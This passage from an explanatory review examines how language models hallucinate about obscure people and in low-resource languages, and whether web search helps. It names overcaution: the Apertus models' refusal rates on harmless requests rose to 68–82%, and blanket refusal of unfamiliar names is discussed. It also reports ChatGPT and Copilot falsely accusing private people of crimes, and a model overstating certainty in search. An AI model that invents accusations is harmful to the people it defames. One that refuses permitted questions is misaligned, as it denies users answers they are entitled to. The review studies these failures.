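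| | Region-agnostic, original language | Region-agnostic, English | Region-embedded, original language | Region-embedded, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 55.7% |

All four models did 6–12 points better on region-embedded questions in the original language. Part of this advantage may come from flaws in the translations. The region-agnostic questions give a rough estimate of that part, since the facts they test are equally available in English. Subtracting the difference on those questions leaves an advantage of 5–8 points. The true figure could be lower, because a translator is more likely to mistranslate the name of a folk instrument than an equation.

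Weaker models showed the opposite pattern. Of the 19 open-weight models in the results, all except Gemma 4-31B did better in English overall. A speaker of a small language may therefore get better answers about local matters by using their own language with a frontier model and English with a weaker one.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) helps explain the contrast. On questions unrelated to culture, the models it tested did better in English than in any of 13 other languages, even French and Chinese. The paper uses this gap as a baseline for judging scores on questions about local culture. A model may find a local fact more easily in the local language but still score lower there because it is worse at that language in general. The frontier models in INCLUDE-2.0 have little or no such weakness on average, so the local advantage is visible in their scores.

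A local language can also have an advantage in longer answers. Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, asked GPT-4 for biographies of the people who led each country in 2015. They requested the biographies in nine languages, translated them into English and measured their precision against English Wikipedia. Here are four of the languages:

| | African leaders | Asian leaders | All leaders |
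|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 64% | 59% | 62% |
| Spanish | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| English | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Chinese | 45% | 48% | 49% |

Of the nine languages, Swahili had the highest precision for African leaders, but its small lead over English could be due to chance. In Chinese, GPT-4 stated more correct facts about leaders from East Asia than from any other region. However, precision for Asia as a whole was 13 points lower in Chinese than in English, so Chinese is not necessarily the best language for asking about East Asia.

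A language's script may matter more than the amount of text available in it. Claude 3 Opus had a precision of 62–70% in the five languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Swahili, but only 36–45% in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Korean. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, which had a precision of 58–65% in the first group and 51–58% in the second. The amount of text can't explain these results, since Chinese has far more than Swahili. Shafayat and colleagues wrote the leaders' names in the script of each language, and a model might not connect an unfamiliar spelling with a person described in its training data, though they did not test this explanation.

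Models built for a region may also do better on local facts. *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. Krutrim-2, a model trained mainly on Indian languages, did worse than the GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 models on general facts but slightly better on facts about India. As a group, the 14 models still did best in English.

### Three studies that disagree about false statements

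NaijaFacts and INCLUDE-2.0 test current frontier models, but they measure only how often the models answer correctly. NaijaFacts counts a refusal as wrong, and INCLUDE-2.0 asks the model to choose from four options, so neither shows whether these models make more false statements in small languages. The studies that measured false statements directly used open models and reached conflicting results.

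Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, asked six models in 19 languages for biographies of 485 well-known people. They checked the biographies against Wikipedia with the FActScore method. Precision was lower in languages with less text on the web.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) found the opposite. They put about 51,000 questions in 30 languages to 11 small models from six families, and used a trained detector to estimate the share of hallucinated tokens in the answers. This share was unrelated to the amount of web text or the number of Wikipedia articles in a language. It was lowest in Sindhi (5.8%), which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest in Hebrew (16.8%).

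Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, again found more errors in smaller languages. In their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question about it. They tested five models and used a detector to find answers that contained at least one hallucinated token:

| | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
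| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The studies differ in several ways that affect their results:

| | Chataigner and colleagues | ul Islam and colleagues | Thoresen and Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | Memory | Memory | Supplied passage |
| Same questions in every language | Yes | No | No |
| Parameters in the models | 7–72 billion | 2–9 billion | 0.6–70 billion |
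| Unit of error | Statement | Token | Token and answer |
| More errors in small languages | Yes | No | Yes |

**Answer length** accounts for part of the confusion. Models write less in languages they handle poorly, so the number of errors in an answer and the share of the answer that is wrong can move in opposite directions. Multiplying out the averages that Chataigner and colleagues report for biographies requested in each language and checked against English Wikipedia gives a rough count of unsupported statements:

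| Text available in the language | Statements per biography | Precision | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (English) | 82 | 72% | 59 | 23 |
| High (such as Spanish) | 73 | 69% | 51 | 22 |
| Medium (such as Hindi) | 59 | 61% | 36 | 23 |
| Low (such as Swahili) | 34 | 48% | 16 | 18 |

A biography in a low-resource language had slightly fewer unsupported statements than one in English, but only about a quarter as many supported ones. Both versions therefore contain about as many falsehoods about the person, but a reader of the Swahili version should trust each statement much less. The study by ul Islam and colleagues likewise found more hallucinated text per answer in large languages, where answers were longer. But answer length can't explain why the studies disagree, because ul Islam and colleagues adjusted their rate for length and still found no disadvantage for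 small languages.

A more likely reason is that they asked different questions in each language. They had GPT-4 write questions about randomly chosen articles of at least 2,000 characters from each language's own Wikipedia, using only Wikipedias with enough collaborative editing. If the longer articles in Sindhi are mostly about well-known subjects, the Sindhi questions would be easier than the Hebrew ones, which could hide a language effect. Nobody has checked how famous the subjects were. Chataigner and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about the same people in every language.

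Thoresen and Smart's test gives the model a passage that contains the answer, so the model does not need to remember anything about the subject. Errors come mainly from misreading the passage or adding to it. A model could read Icelandic badly and still know a lot about Iceland when asked in English. The result is good evidence of a language effect, but little evidence about whether models know less about Icelanders.

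Model size also affects the hallucination rate. The 60% rate for Icelandic comes from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the main chatbots. The rate for the 70-billion-parameter model was 19%, but it was still about six times as likely to hallucinate in Icelandic as in English.

Ul Islam and colleagues found that models supporting more languages hallucinate more, but the evidence is limited. They report a correlation of 0.88 with a p-value of 0.049, which is consistent with only five data points. Gemma, which officially supports only English, had the lowest hallucination rates, while EuroLLM, which supports 35 languages, had higher ones. These models differ in many other ways, including their training data, so the number of languages may not be the cause.

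**Short reference articles** can make models look less accurate in small languages than they are, just as they can for obscure people. When Chataigner and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia in the same language instead of English Wikipedia, precision fell from 61% to 48% for medium-resource languages and from 48% to 44% for low-resource ones. Shafayat and colleagues found that shorter reference articles gave less accurate scores. They chose 100 people with long Swahili articles, but even those articles averaged 866 words after translation, compared with 5,003 for the English articles about the same people. Combining articles from several languages made the scores more accurate.

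Definitions of hallucination also vary. Terdalkar and colleagues count replies in the wrong language as hallucinations, even if the facts are right. The average score across all their tasks was 0.23 under strict marking, but 0.385 when they accepted answers in the wrong language and small differences in wording.

The comparison by Chataigner and colleagues that used English Wikipedia for every language is the most informative of these because it kept both the people and the reference the same. Precision fell from 72% in English to 48% in low-resource languages, which supports a real language effect in the models they tested. However, GPT-4 translated the biographies before the check and may have introduced errors. The models also rarely replied in Malay or Javanese when asked to, which left few biographies in those languages. The subjects were mostly American, so the drop doesn't show how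 well the models know Tamil or Swahili speakers.

Chataigner and colleagues also wrote the request in English but asked for the biography in the other language. For low-resource languages, this raised precision from 48% to 57%. In NaijaFacts, changing the language of the answer made almost no difference. Although the models and tasks differ, both results suggest that the language of the question matters more than the language of the answer.

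### How well hallucination detectors work in each language

Checking thousands of answers by hand in 30 languages is too expensive for most researchers, so they train detectors to find the errors. If a detector works less well in small languages, its estimates of a model's error rate in those languages will be unreliable, because missed errors lower the estimate and false alarms raise it.

In their 30-language study, ul Islam and colleagues tried to correct for both kinds of mistake:

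estimated hallucination rate = (P × D) / (R × N)

Here, D is the number of tokens the detector flags and N is the total number of tokens. P is the detector's precision, the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and R is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. About 600 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. These are 75% of all the hallucinated tokens, so there are about 800 in total, and the hallucination rate is about 8%.

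The correction depends on accurate values of P and R. For 25 of the 30 languages, the researchers measured them on errors that GPT-4 had deliberately inserted into text, which may be easier to detect than the errors models make on their own. They had human annotations for only Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. In those five, rates based on the human annotations and rates based on GPT-4's labels had a correlation of 0.83. But all five have a lot of digital text, and Sindhi and Hebrew had no human annotations. The low rate for Sindhi could mean that the detector missed many errors.

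Thoresen and Smart trained their detectors on errors that GPT-5-mini had inserted. In tests on German and Danish, the detectors misclassified about 10% of tokens, which is more than the 7–8% error rates measured for the larger models in Danish. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may be more common in smaller languages, and add that models split words in these languages into more pieces, which gives a detector more chances to flag something. Some of Icelandic's high rate may therefore be an artefact, though a detector would need to be far worse in Icelandic than in Danish to produce all of it.

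Tests of the detectors themselves give mixed results. Datta and colleagues tested detectors that look at a model's internal activity or compare several of its answers to the same question. On questions about capitals, a detector based on the model's attention, which tracks how it weighs different parts of the text, averaged these scores across four models (0.5 is chance):

| | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
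|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same language | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trained only on English | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The models' accuracy on these questions fell by more than half in all three Indian languages, but the detectors' scores fell much less. Even in Urdu, a model's internal activity often differs between false and correct answers, so developers could in principle train it to decline to answer. But a detector trained only on English was hardly better than guessing in Urdu. Training one detector on all the languages worked nearly as well as training one for each. The detectors were less robust on academic multiple-choice questions, where their scores in Bengali fell by about a fifth and the models' accuracy fell by about a third.

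Detectors do worse in languages with even less text. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, tested a more elaborate detector on questions and answers translated from English. With one of the models, it scored 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French and 0.89 in Bengali, but 0.79 in Amharic, the main language of government in Ethiopia. The best rival detectors scored 0.53–0.62 in Amharic. The drop in Bengali is about as small as in Datta and colleagues' tests, so the two studies are compatible. Translated test data may inflate the scores of all these detectors, because it leaves out the local names and topics that Amharic speakers would ask about.

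Even a frontier model checks claims less accurately in some languages than in others. In *AfrIFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether claims were true when given the relevant evidence. It scored about 98 out of 100 in English and averaged about 82 in ten African languages. Its lowest score, 71, was in Swahili, which has more digital text than most of the others, so the amount of text again does not fully explain the differences. *Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also found that models detected hallucinations best in English, and worst in Hindi.

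Automatic measures can also contradict each other. Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, scored chatbot replies with two existing measures of factual consistency. On one set of conversations, GPT-4o's Hindi replies scored 99.9 out of 100 on one measure and 8.1 on the other. Depending on which measure they used, researchers could conclude that GPT-4o almost never hallucinates in Hindi or that it nearly always does.

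People who use commercial chatbots also cannot run detectors that rely on a model's internal activity, because companies do not give outsiders access to it. A company could run such a detector itself, but Datta and colleagues' results suggest that the company would need examples of right and wrong answers in each language. These examples are hardest to collect for the smallest languages. The detector tests by Datta and colleagues and by Alvi and colleagues did not include any Indigenous language of the Americas or Australia, and neither did the biography experiments in 19 and nine languages.

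## Whether web search closes the gap

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. This is a form of retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to the model with the question. Retrieval should make fame matter less, because a model that can read a novelist's birthday on a web page doesn't need to have learned it in training. In Moayeri and colleagues' test of country statistics, web search nearly eliminated one model's gap between rich and poor countries.

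But the World Bank publishes the same statistics for every country, while some people have thousands of web pages about them and others have none. When documentation is this uneven, search helps more with rare subjects than common ones, though in the clearest experiment so far most of the gap remained.

### Where a search can fail

Models that can search the web don't always do so. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how Wired tested assistants on the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Some gave wildly inaccurate answers, even though the event was widely reported. Without a search, a model can rely only on what it learned in training, which is least reliable for obscure subjects.

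If the model does search, it has to write a useful query. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) describes a model that came across 米, an abbreviation for the United States in Japanese newspapers. The model took it for a surname and searched for "Mi surname", so it never found the right page.

The search system then ranks the pages it finds and passes the top few to the model. According to Popular Science, chatbots weigh a page's relevance as well as its prominence, so a little-known site can rank highly. But an obscure person may have no page about them, or only one that ranks too low to reach the model.

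The model also has to work out whether a page is about the right person. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) treats "name collision" as its own kind of ambiguity and notes that sometimes only the user can say who they meant. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that compiles an expert's public work, but first asks the user to choose if the name could refer to, for example, either an economist or a basketball coach. Other systems settle on someone too early. In a case from *SearchAuditor* (2026), the model Kimi-K2.6 was trying to identify a person from a list of clues. After a few searches, it wrote that the results "clearly point to" a particular economist, although it had not yet confirmed the details.

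Even with the right page, the model can misread it or add something that isn't there.

These failures compound. Suppose a page with the right fact exists for 70% of questions about obscure people, a search finds it 80% of the time, the model picks the right namesake 90% of the time, and it reads the page correctly 95% of the time. The model would then get about 48% of the answers right from the web. If the rates for famous people were 100%, 98%, 99% and 95%, it would get about 92% right, even though it reads the pages no more accurately.

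### Search models in 2024

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of search on rare subjects in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*. They collected the names of 7,919 people, places, products and other entities from real chatbot conversations. About half of these entities had no Wikipedia page. They asked 15 models for a paragraph about each entity and checked each answer against up to ten web pages. Their strict score gives credit only if the model answers and every statement in the answer is correct.

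Models without search scored much lower on rarer names, while models with search were less affected. The researchers estimated rarity from how unpredictable each name was to Llama-3-8B. Even with search, the models they compared were less accurate on subjects without a Wikipedia page. Turning search off lowered the scores of three of the four search models and raised the score of the fourth, Perplexity's Sonar-Large.

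The strict score penalizes long answers, since each extra statement is another chance to be wrong, and search models tended to write more. Comparing Perplexity's two models with the Llama models they build on gives a fuller picture. The last column is a rough estimate from the averages:

| | Precision, all subjects | Precision, people | Statements per answer | Unsupported statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
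| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 67% | 27 | 6 |
| Sonar-Small, with search | 84% | 77% | 45 | 7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87% | 81% | 30 | 4 |
| Sonar-Large, with search | 85% | 78% | 41 | 6 |

Sonar-Small was 10 points more precise about people than Llama-3-8B, but across all subjects its longer answers contained slightly more unsupported statements. The comparison may be unfair to the search models, because some of their true statements may have come from pages the researchers didn't collect and been counted as unsupported. Perplexity may also have changed the Llama models in ways other than adding search.

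Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported statements from two other search models, Command R and Command R+, to find the causes. In 52 cases the model had the right page but didn't follow it, and in 21 the pages contradicted each other. For instance, one page listed the computer scientist Dongmei Zhang as an assistant managing director at Microsoft Research Asia and another listed her as a deputy managing director. Only five errors came from retrieving the wrong material. In another 33 cases, the automatic checker had made the mistake.

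The researchers had removed names with several meanings and names for which they found no usable web page. A search is most likely to fail for people with such names, so the result of five out of 119 does not show that retrieval is almost solved.

### Pages that the ranking misses

Many retrieval systems rank pages by converting the query and each page into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (*With Argus Eyes*, 2026) tested how well such systems find randomly chosen subjects. For each subject, they used something linked to it in Wikidata as the query, such as Romanesque architecture for a particular church. They mixed the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article with 799 paragraphs about things unrelated to the query, and checked whether the system ranked the subject's paragraph in the top 50.

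One standard system, Contriever, succeeded only about 11% of the time. Random ordering would have succeeded 6% of the time.

That 89% failure rate is more relevant to questions that describe a person without naming them, such as who led a town's campaign for flood defences, than to searches for someone's name. A name is a much easier query than a related topic, and web search engines also match exact words.

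The study didn't sort subjects by fame, so it also doesn't show that rare subjects are harder to find than famous ones. For that claim, Taghavi and colleagues rely on earlier research in which similar systems did much worse than keyword search on simple questions about entities, and worked mainly for entities common in their training data. In their own experiment, the misses were systematic, since they could predict how hard a subject would be to find from its list of numbers alone, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78. Adding short background passages about the hard-to-find subjects improved the rankings, so a page that mentions someone without explaining who they are may be harder to find than one that explains it.

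### How much of the gap search removes

Pengpun and colleagues measured the effect of search on rare subjects more directly. They gave models an image and a passage in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese with a name marked in it, and asked for the title of the matching English Wikipedia article. Their best system was an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering and can search Wikipedia repeatedly.

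They defined rarity in 15 ways and looked at the rarest 5% of entities on each measure. The accuracy of this model without search follows from the gains they report:

| | Without search | With search | Gap to all entities, without search | Gap to all entities, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entities | 84% | 88% | – | – |
| Articles in the fewest languages | 45% | 64% | 39 points | 24 points |
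| Fewest Wikidata statements | 50% | 66% | 35 points | 22 points |
| Fewest Wikipedia categories | 51% | 60% | 33 points | 28 points |

Search added 3.8 points overall and 18.8 points for entities with articles in the fewest languages. It closed about two-fifths of the gap for those entities, but only about a seventh of the gap for entities in the fewest Wikipedia categories. The system with search scored 57.5% on the least-viewed entities, which were among the hardest for it.

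Pengpun and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that sparse documentation hurts accuracy more than studies based on page views would suggest. Cultural Pangea, the best earlier model, was 38 points less accurate on the least-viewed entities than overall, 37 points less accurate on those with the fewest Wikidata statements and 33 points less accurate on those with articles in the fewest languages. Their finding that these measures pick out different entities is better supported. The groups of rare entities overlapped by only 37% on average, so a study that uses page views alone will miss many of the subjects that models get wrong.

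The smallest versions of Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion parameters, did worse overall with search. When the researchers gave keyword search to an 8-billion-parameter version that doesn't reason before answering, its accuracy fell by 5 points overall but rose by 8–13 points on four of the sparsely documented groups. They think irrelevant results displaced answers the model could have given without search, which is less of a risk when it has no information about the subject.

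The best system still made 841 errors. In 72% of them, the right article never appeared in the search results. In another 23.5%, the model considered the right entity but rejected it. Some errors resembled a mix-up between namesakes. In one Indonesian passage, "Kinabalu" meant a parliamentary constituency, but the model chose the city of Kota Kinabalu, which came first in the search results, while the constituency came ninth.

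Zhao and colleagues' models could search for an unambiguous name in English, whereas the model here often had to find an English title from a name in another script. That difference may explain why the 72% seems to conflict with their five in 119. Failed searches made up 77% of the errors in Hindi, Tamil and Japanese, and 63% in Indonesian and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet. A model that searches in English could therefore have difficulty finding someone whose name appears mostly in Tamil newspapers.

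The experiment tests whether a model can identify a subject, which is only part of describing it correctly. Every subject also had an English Wikipedia article, so the results don't cover people without one.

### Subjects missing from the collection

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Salient Knowledge Pathways*, tested a system that retrieves facts to answer questions about people, places and works shown in images. It answered 74% of questions correctly when the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41% when it had fewer than 100. An older system that also used retrieval had nearly the same gap, 71% against 40%. The paper reports no comparison without retrieval, so these figures don't show how much retrieval narrowed the gap.

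These results are also less reliable than Pengpun and colleagues'. Elsewhere in the paper that reports them, the system scores 37.4 on the same test, below its score for even the least-viewed subjects. That figure comes from a different scoring method and apparently a smaller model, and the paper says its two configurations still need to be reconciled.

The paper's breakdown of 1,200 failures is still useful because it includes subjects that the other studies left out. In 26% of the failures, the collection that the system searched had no entry for the subject. In 12%, the collection had an entry but the system didn't find it, and in 8%, the system found the right material but still gave a wrong answer. Most of the rest involved multi-step questions, ambiguous questions, unreadable text in images or unclear causes.

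Mohammad and Bayazıt added more sources by turning Wikidata records into sentences and having the system look up unknown names in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of entities. Accuracy rose from 45% to 53% on the less-viewed half of subjects, but by only about one point on the more-viewed half. This method works only for people who have a record, and many private people are in neither database.

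### Deployed assistants

No published test appears to compare how current search assistants perform on questions about little-known and famous people. The closest evidence is Zhao and colleagues' 2024 results for people, which don't separate people by fame. In *ADAM*, Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system for biographies with lesser-known people in mind. It improved open models substantially and closed ones modestly, but it is a research system rather than a product people use.

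Most tests of commercial assistants cover news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) audited six chatbots on questions about the day's news. In a 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, eight AI search tools had to identify news articles from excerpts, and they answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). TechRound reported that an ordinary web search for the same excerpts returned the right article in its top three results, so the tools often failed even when the page was easy to find. The consumer group Which? tested six AI search tools and also found that they often misread information.

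Search may also make assistants less likely to decline to answer. In Zhao and colleagues' test, models with search generally abstained less than those without. NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation, reported that the share of questions chatbots left unanswered fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, according to Popular Information. The report doesn't show that search caused the fall. But if an assistant answers whenever a search returns something, it could make more errors per question about people for whom the search finds little information or finds pages about someone else.

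Citations don't always help users catch these errors. Popular Information describes Gemini attributing claims to one source but linking to another or to none.

### The part that search leaves

Web search helps most when a model fails to recall a fact. Calderon and colleagues found that current models often store a rare fact but can't recall it, and a model doesn't need to recall a fact if it finds a page that states it. Search should therefore make answers much more accurate for someone with a distinctive name and an accurate, detailed staff page, even if they are unknown outside their workplace.

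Web search helps much less when a person has no page, has a page only in a language the model doesn't search, or shares a name with someone better documented. It also can't correct a false page, and an obscure person may have no second page that contradicts it. Drawing on web pages doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as the lawsuits over false statements in Google's AI Overviews illustrate.

Search could make things worse for some people. A model that doesn't recognize a private person's name may decline to answer, but if it can search, it might find a news story about someone with the same name who was convicted of a crime and attribute the crime to the wrong person. The answer would link to a real article, which could make it more convincing than one the model made up without searching.

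## Arve Hjalmar Holmen and other private people falsely described

Benchmarks mostly leave out people without a public record, so much of the evidence about private people comes from those who looked themselves up. In two well-known cases, ChatGPT described a Norwegian as a murderer, and Microsoft's Copilot described a German court reporter as a child abuser. The two errors probably had different causes, and a fix for one may not prevent the other.

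### The answer about Holmen

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" among other prompts, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. He was not a public figure, and nobody had ever accused him of a crime. ChatGPT replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that he had received Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

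The story was false, but some of its details about Holmen were true. In its complaint on his behalf, noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, confirmed that he comes from Trondheim and has three sons. The age gap between his sons was also close to the one in the answer.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that it is unclear how ChatGPT arrived at these details. Holmen may have mentioned his family in another prompt, or his name may have appeared next to the town's in the training text. It could also be coincidence. If a model making up a Norwegian crime story picks one of ten towns, and gives the family three sons in one story out of 20, it would get both right once in 200 stories. ChatGPT has many users, and those who get a false story with true details are more likely to report it, so a few such matches would be unsurprising.

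The complaint doesn't allege that anyone else received the answer. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read it and believe it. Few people look up a private person, but an accusation of this kind can do serious damage even if only one person reads it.

### The data protection complaint

noyb filed the complaint with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. It relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that also applies in Norway. Article 5(1)(d) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People can also demand that an organization correct or delete false data about them.

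*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) calls defamation the "obvious first port of call" for someone in this position. Some people have sued AI companies for damages. English defamation law requires a published falsehood that tends to damage the person's reputation. The GDPR's accuracy principle is broader, and even a wrong birthday can breach it.

noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and to fine-tune its model until it produced accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

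OpenAI had replied to Holmen's own complaint with a template. According to DLN News (2025), OpenAI later said it had updated the version of ChatGPT that produced the answer about Holmen. noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it began searching the web for people's names, but argues that the false information may still be in the model. noyb also argues that a notice saying ChatGPT "can make mistakes" doesn't relieve OpenAI of its duty to be accurate.

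Whether an invented statement counts as personal data is unsettled. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen would probably qualify, since it gave his full name and read like a summary of news reports.

A false statement is harder to correct in a language model than in a database, where someone can find the entry and change it. The model may contain no false entry about Holmen, only a tendency to produce a story when it lacks information. noyb's first complaint against OpenAI, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date but could block it from appearing in response to certain prompts.

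The *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes another attempt to use these rights. In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI explained that its training data has no index by person, so it could search for a specific identifier but could not find every passage about them. It searched for the person's email address and found no instance of it. It agreed to filter their verified personal data out of future training. The person never told the Commission whether this was satisfactory, and the Commission treated the complaint as resolved in April 2025.

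Such filtering may suit someone who wants privacy, but it could fail to help someone in Holmen's position, or even make errors about them more likely, because it removes true information that the model could draw on.

The Holmen complaint was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after it was filed, according to noyb's case log. noyb had wanted Norway to decide the case, arguing that OpenAI controls its models from San Francisco and uses its Dublin office mainly for sales. But the Irish commission had become the lead authority by June 2025. The complaint about the date of birth had similarly moved from Austria to Ireland and was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's log for that case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

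Once OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, EU rules sent ongoing cases to the Irish authority. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that this transfer may have slowed enforcement. Italy's authority was the only one to have published a final decision about ChatGPT's first months.

### Invention and wrong association

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who spent years reporting on criminal trials. In 2024, Copilot described him as the offender in the kind of case he had covered, including child abuse. (DLN News lists a German journalist falsely named as a child abuser among ChatGPT's errors, but the chatbot in Bernklau's case was Copilot.)

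Holmen's case looks like what Cheang and colleagues call an unassociated hallucination, in which the answer hardly depends on who the person is. ChatGPT may have had little information beyond a Norwegian name. News reports are one of the few kinds of text that introduce ordinary people by their full names, often because of a crime or an accident, which may be why ChatGPT invented a crime story. If so, it could have invented a similar story when given another unfamiliar Norwegian name.

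Bernklau's case looks like an associated hallucination. His name appeared next to accounts of abuse and convictions because he had written them, so a different name would not have produced the same answer. Copilot apparently connected his name with the crimes but described him as the defendant instead of the author.

Nobody has confirmed either diagnosis, and outsiders cannot run Cheang and colleagues' test on ChatGPT or Copilot. The model may also have learned something about Holmen, since its answer about him included true details.

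Models can learn to decline to answer when they don't recognize a name, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. This would have protected Holmen but probably not Bernklau, whose name appeared on many articles. It may no longer protect Holmen either. News outlets around the world have now printed his name next to the words "murdered" and "children", so a future model could recognize his name and make the same mistake Copilot made about Bernklau.

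### A developer's test for private people

AI developers rarely publish tests for this kind of harm. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes one exception, a test called "Private Person Defamation". Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public research institutions. The test was part of a manual review that could have blocked the models' release.

Xu and colleagues tested for two failures. In the first, which they tested with a two-stage prompt, a model treats a lawsuit that never happened as real. In the second, it writes a biography with enough correct details to identify a real private person but gives false information about that person's life, which closely resembles the answer about Holmen. They ran the tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it is a low-resource language with a different alphabet and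 many speakers in Switzerland.

The models refused to write the vast majority of the biographies. The rest came with disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person. The models also almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. Results varied a lot by language and name. Xu and colleagues judged the models better in this respect than other common open models and did not block the release.

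They did not publish the names, the exact prompts, the number of people or any rates, partly to avoid helping malicious users. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the high variability reflects chance, the fame of the people or something about the names. The published results also include no control cases with real lawsuits, so a model could pass this test by denying every lawsuit, including real ones.

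The same report includes standard tests of hallucination, with results for models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters:

| | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entities: declined | 87% | 88% |
| Real entities: declined | 13% | 17% |
| Real entities: answered correctly | 15% | 23% |
| Real entities: answered wrongly | 72% | 60% |

The models usually declined to answer questions about things that don't exist, but they answered most short questions about real things incorrectly. They may therefore be fairly safe for people whose names they have never encountered and much less safe for people with some public record. An unknown person like Holmen would then be better protected than a published reporter like Bernklau. This is an inference, because the test's real entities come from Wikipedia and most of the questions were not accusations.

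Some of the refusals may also come from a general tendency to refuse. During the later stages of training, refusal rates on a set of supposedly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 4% to 82% for the smaller model and from 3% to 68% for the larger one. Some of those requests should be refused, so the final rates overstate the problem, but such large increases suggest that the models became more reluctant to answer many kinds of question.

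### Who the available fixes protect

Companies have responded to false descriptions of people by making models decline to answer more often, blocking names and adding web search. There is little evidence about how well these measures work after an incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified the responses reported in 6,893 entries from AI incident databases, but did not record whether the organizations actually took those steps or whether the steps reduced the harm.

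Declining to discuss private people would have prevented the answer about Holmen, and people who want to stay private would lose nothing. But it is hard to decide who is private. If a model treats unfamiliar people as private, it will also refuse to discuss a little-known scientist or a village mayor, whose work others have good reason to ask about. Women and minorities whom journalists and Wikipedia editors have overlooked would be among those most likely to be excluded.

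In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher in Sweden, gives AI models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counts the errors himself. He is well placed to do this because he knows the facts and has no known namesakes. Of the 33 models in his ranking, 13 made no errors, while Grok 4 made nine and the open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

The errors were mostly wrong dates, universities and supervisors, along with awards he never won and software he didn't write. One model credited him with a tool his former students had built, which looks like a mistaken association. None of the errors he lists is an accusation of a crime.

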